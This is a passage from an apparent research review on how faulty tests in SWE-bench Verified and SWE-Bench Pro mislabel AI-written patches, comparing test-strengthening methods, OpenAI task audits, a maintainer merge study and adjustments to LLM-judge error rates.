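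UTBoost gives a much lower estimate. It uses GPT-4o to write extra tests from the issue and the official tests, and two of the researchers review any case where an agent's patch and the developers' fix give different results. The researchers found 26 Verified tasks with insufficient tests. On those tasks, 92 of the 584 passing patches (15.7%) were wrong, but this percentage does not apply to the other tasks. They also repaired the benchmark's log-reading program, which had misread some test names. With the extra tests and the repaired program, the leading agent lost 7 of its 275 passing patches (2.5%).

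The highest estimate comes from Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, which has the same first author as UTBoost. The method uses GPT-5 and has two stages:

- **Covering the changed code.** The model writes tests from the issue, the developers' fix and the official tests. It loosens tests that depend on details of that fix, then adds tests for related lines of code that no test has run.
- **Attacking the tests.** The model writes faulty versions of the fix that still pass the official tests. Three model calls vote on whether each version is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves like the real fix. The model then writes tests to catch the faulty versions that the new tests still miss, and loosens any tests that reject equivalent ones.

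The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents. All of these patches had passed the official tests, but 2,184 of them (19.78%), spread over 251 of the 500 tasks, failed the new ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Scores fell by 14.56 percentage points on average.

The table compares the estimates. The percentages for UTBoost and the reduced version of SWE-ABS are calculated from counts in the SWE-ABS paper.

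| Check | Passing patches | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All of the project's own tests | 877, from three agents | 7.8% |
| PatchDiff and manual review | the same 877 | 11.0% |
| UTBoost's tests | 11,041, from 30 agents | 1.0% |
| SWE-ABS, without 53 tasks whose new tests were too strict | the same 11,041 | 15.2% |
| SWE-ABS, after correcting those tests | the same 11,041 | 19.8% |

The two test-writing methods differ mainly in test quality. UTBoost used an older model that did not see the developers' fix. GPT-5's first draft of the SWE-ABS tests, before the extra coverage or the attacks, lowered scores by 10.34 points on average, while UTBoost's tests lowered them by 0.70. UTBoost's 1.0% therefore mostly reflects how little its tests can detect.

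PatchDiff and SWE-ABS also differ in what they count as wrong. In the PatchDiff study, Wang and colleagues left a patch undecided if the issue allowed more than one behaviour. SWE-ABS counts every patch that fails its final tests as wrong, and those tests come partly from the developers' fix.

One of its examples is a Django task about passing a database password to PostgreSQL through an environment variable. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. 25 patches that skip this step passed the official test, which used only a text password. The new test uses other types, such as a number. Some developers would call the missing conversion a bug, while others would say the password should already be text.

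Generated tests are often too strict, as the previous section showed, and the SWE-ABS tests had this problem at first. In a manual check, the researchers found 53 tasks whose new tests required patches to match details of the developers' fix, and they corrected those tests. They also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error and found 47 with faulty logic and 35 with incomplete fixes, but they did not report whether any of the 100 were correct. The rejected 19.78% may therefore include some correct patches. The new tests can also miss mistakes.

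It seems reasonable to assume that 11–20% of passing patches on Verified are wrong, a range that includes the 16.7% Shen and colleagues estimated for Django patches. If so, and if GPT-6 Sol treated these patches like other wrong ones, its true median recall in Li's experiment would be 82–87% instead of 77.8%. With equal numbers of passing and failing patches, its precision would be 59–62% instead of the measured 66%. The judge would then reject fewer correct patches than measured, but more of the patches it keeps would be wrong.

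### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI looked for faulty tasks among the 731 public ones in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter read each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then examined these:

- **Agents with a human decision.** Agents based on Codex explored the repository, ran tests and studied why attempts had failed. After several independent repeats, a researcher read the summaries and made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
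- **Software engineers.** Five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They formed an opinion from the problem statement, the tests and the developers' fix before they saw the automated analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, a category that includes more than over-strict tests. Three of the four main kinds of fault can make a correct patch fail: tests that demand unstated implementation details, prompts that leave out requirements, and prompts that point to the wrong behaviour. The fourth, tests that check too little, lets wrong patches pass. It was the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agent review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Subtracting these leaves roughly 23–25% of tasks on which a correct patch might fail.

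The audit also does not measure *v*, the share of failing patches that are correct, because a broken task can still have correctly labelled patches. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark had reached 80.3%. If 30% of tasks are broken, the model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. The audit could have missed faults in the 445 tasks that the first filter did not flag. Weak tests may be especially easy to miss, since a wrong patch that passes leaves no failure to investigate. On a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed, the SWE-ABS tests lowered scores by 16.46 points on average, slightly more than on Verified.

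Given the audit, faulty tests could explain much, but not all, of the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of its success rate averaged 73%, but only 35% of its patches passed. If the tests for a quarter of those tasks could reject a correct patch, the true success rate would be at most about 60%.

OpenAI's earlier audit covered Verified, the benchmark used in most of the judge experiments. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. Tests required particular implementation details in 35.5% of the 138 tasks and checked behaviour missing from the description in 18.8%. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. About 82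 tasks were found faulty, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the 362 tasks outside the audit may contain further faults.

Some agents pass overly strict tests because they have memorized the answer. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled the name from Django's release notes. Another agent could write an equally good patch with a different name and fail. If a judge accepted both patches, its verdict on the first would count as correct and its verdict on the second as a false acceptance.

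The maintainers in the study described below checked only 31 of the failing patches on Verified, so it is unclear how many are correct. If one in ten were correct, GPT-6 Sol's actual false acceptance rate would be about 36% instead of 40%. If one in five were correct, the rate would be about 31%, so the judge would still accept many wrong patches.

### What maintainers would merge

Developers may refuse a patch that passes every test. In a study from March 2026, four active maintainers of three Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches on GitHub. The patches came from five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The main analysis used only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, but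 they knew that the patches had passed a set of tests.

The maintainers accepted between about a third and a half of the passing patches, depending on the model. Some of the refusals reflect strict or inconsistent reviewing rather than poor patches. To estimate this effect, the researchers also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

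The researchers corrected for this by dividing each model's score by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge for 34% of issues gets a corrected score of 50%. Even after the correction, roughly half of the passing AI patches would not be merged. On average, the models' corrected scores were 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without the correction.

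The correction is rough because the 68% comes from only 47 human patches and could be off by about 13 points either way. Dividing by it also assumes that reviewers wrongly reject AI patches as often as human ones. The maintainers may have recognised some human patches, which were already part of their projects. That would make the 68% too high and the correction too small. Google's raters also often disagreed when each used their own rubric, so a single reviewer's decision is an unreliable label.

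The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal: the patch did not solve the issue, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. Only the first two mean the tests passed a faulty patch. A patch with poor style or needless complexity can still fix the bug, so the refusal rate does not measure how many passing patches are wrong.

The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on quality than the Claude models.

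The right label therefore depends on what the judge has to decide. Li's judges had to decide whether a patch fixes the issue and passes the tests, so a maintainer's refusal for poor style can't be used to measure their accuracy. Meta's judge had to predict whether an engineer would accept the patch, so a maintainer's refusal for any reason is a better label than a test result.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). This seems to contradict OpenAI's audits, but the sample was small and not random, and the true share could be as high as 18%. The maintainers applied a stricter standard, so they might have rejected a working patch for poor quality. OpenAI's reviewers looked only for faults in the task and concentrated on tasks where models often failed.

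### A second opinion on Li's labels

Li tested how much label errors could affect the results for the three main judges by having GPT-5.5 re-check 489 patches from all 35 agents. The judges and the tests had disagreed on most of these patches. GPT-5.5 labeled each patch correct or incorrect, working blind and using the developers' fix as a reference.

| Test result | Judges' verdict | GPT-5.5 disagreed with the test result |
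|---|---|---|
| Failed | Most judges accepted | 41 of 175 (23.4%) |
| Passed | Most judges rejected | 86 of 175 (49.1%) |
| Failed | All judges rejected | 2 of 69 (2.9%) |
| Passed | All judges accepted | 2 of 70 (2.9%) |

In 18 of the 41 cases in the first row, GPT-5.5 also noted that the tests might require more than the issue does, a fault OpenAI often found.

Li then used these rates to adjust the judges' error rates. The average false acceptance rate fell from 58.9% to 56.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 60.6% to 56.6% for GPT-5 mini, and from 36.7% to 34.3% for GPT-6 Sol. These drops of 2 to 4 percentage points look small next to disagreement rates of 23% and 49%.

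Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose a judge accepts 60 of 100 failing patches, and 14 of those 60 (23%) are actually correct. Reclassifying the 14 as correct reduces the false acceptances from 60 to 46, but it also reduces the number of wrong patches from 100 to 86. Instead of dropping by 23 points, the false acceptance rate therefore falls from 60% to 53%.

Li's adjustment reduces the drop further in two ways. It treats some passing patches as wrong, which adds false acceptances for any judge that accepted them. It also estimates the chance of a label error from the three judges' combined votes rather than from each judge's own verdict. If GPT-6 Sol rejected a failing patch that the other two accepted, the adjustment assigns a substantial chance that the patch was correct, so GPT-6 Sol gets less credit for rejecting it.

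The 49.1% mainly affects the false rejection rate, which also fell after the adjustment. Suppose a judge rejects 12 of 100 passing patches, and 6 of those 12 are in fact wrong. The judge then has 6 false rejections among 94 correct patches, a rate of about 6% instead of 12%. If GPT-5.5 is right, Li's judges reject noticeably fewer correct patches than the test labels indicate, but accept almost as many wrong ones.

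One of Li's main findings, that judges accept more wrong patches from stronger agents, also holds after the adjustment. GPT-5.5 did not dispute stronger agents' failures more often than weaker agents' failures.

However, GPT-5.5 is also a language model reading a patch, and two of the three judges are also from OpenAI. If it shares the judges' biases, it will agree with them too often when they disagree with the tests, which would make the 23.4% and 49.1% too high. It may also label a correct patch wrong because it differs from the developers' fix, as other judges given a reference fix have done.

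Errors that GPT-5.5 shares with the judges matter most when the judges and the tests agree. If a wrong patch passes the tests and all three judges accept it, GPT-5.5 may accept it too and leave the label error undetected. For the judge that rejects 12 of 100 passing patches, GPT-5.5's rates would imply that about 9 of the 100 are wrong, while SWE-ABS would imply about 20. If SWE-ABS is closer to the truth, GPT-5.5 missed more than half of the wrong patches that passed. The judges' actual false acceptance rates could then be slightly higher than the measured ones, rather than lower.

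Running stronger tests on the same patches or having engineers review them would help settle this. Li has prepared a blind review in which two people label the 489 patches, but neither had submitted any labels when the latest version of the paper appeared.
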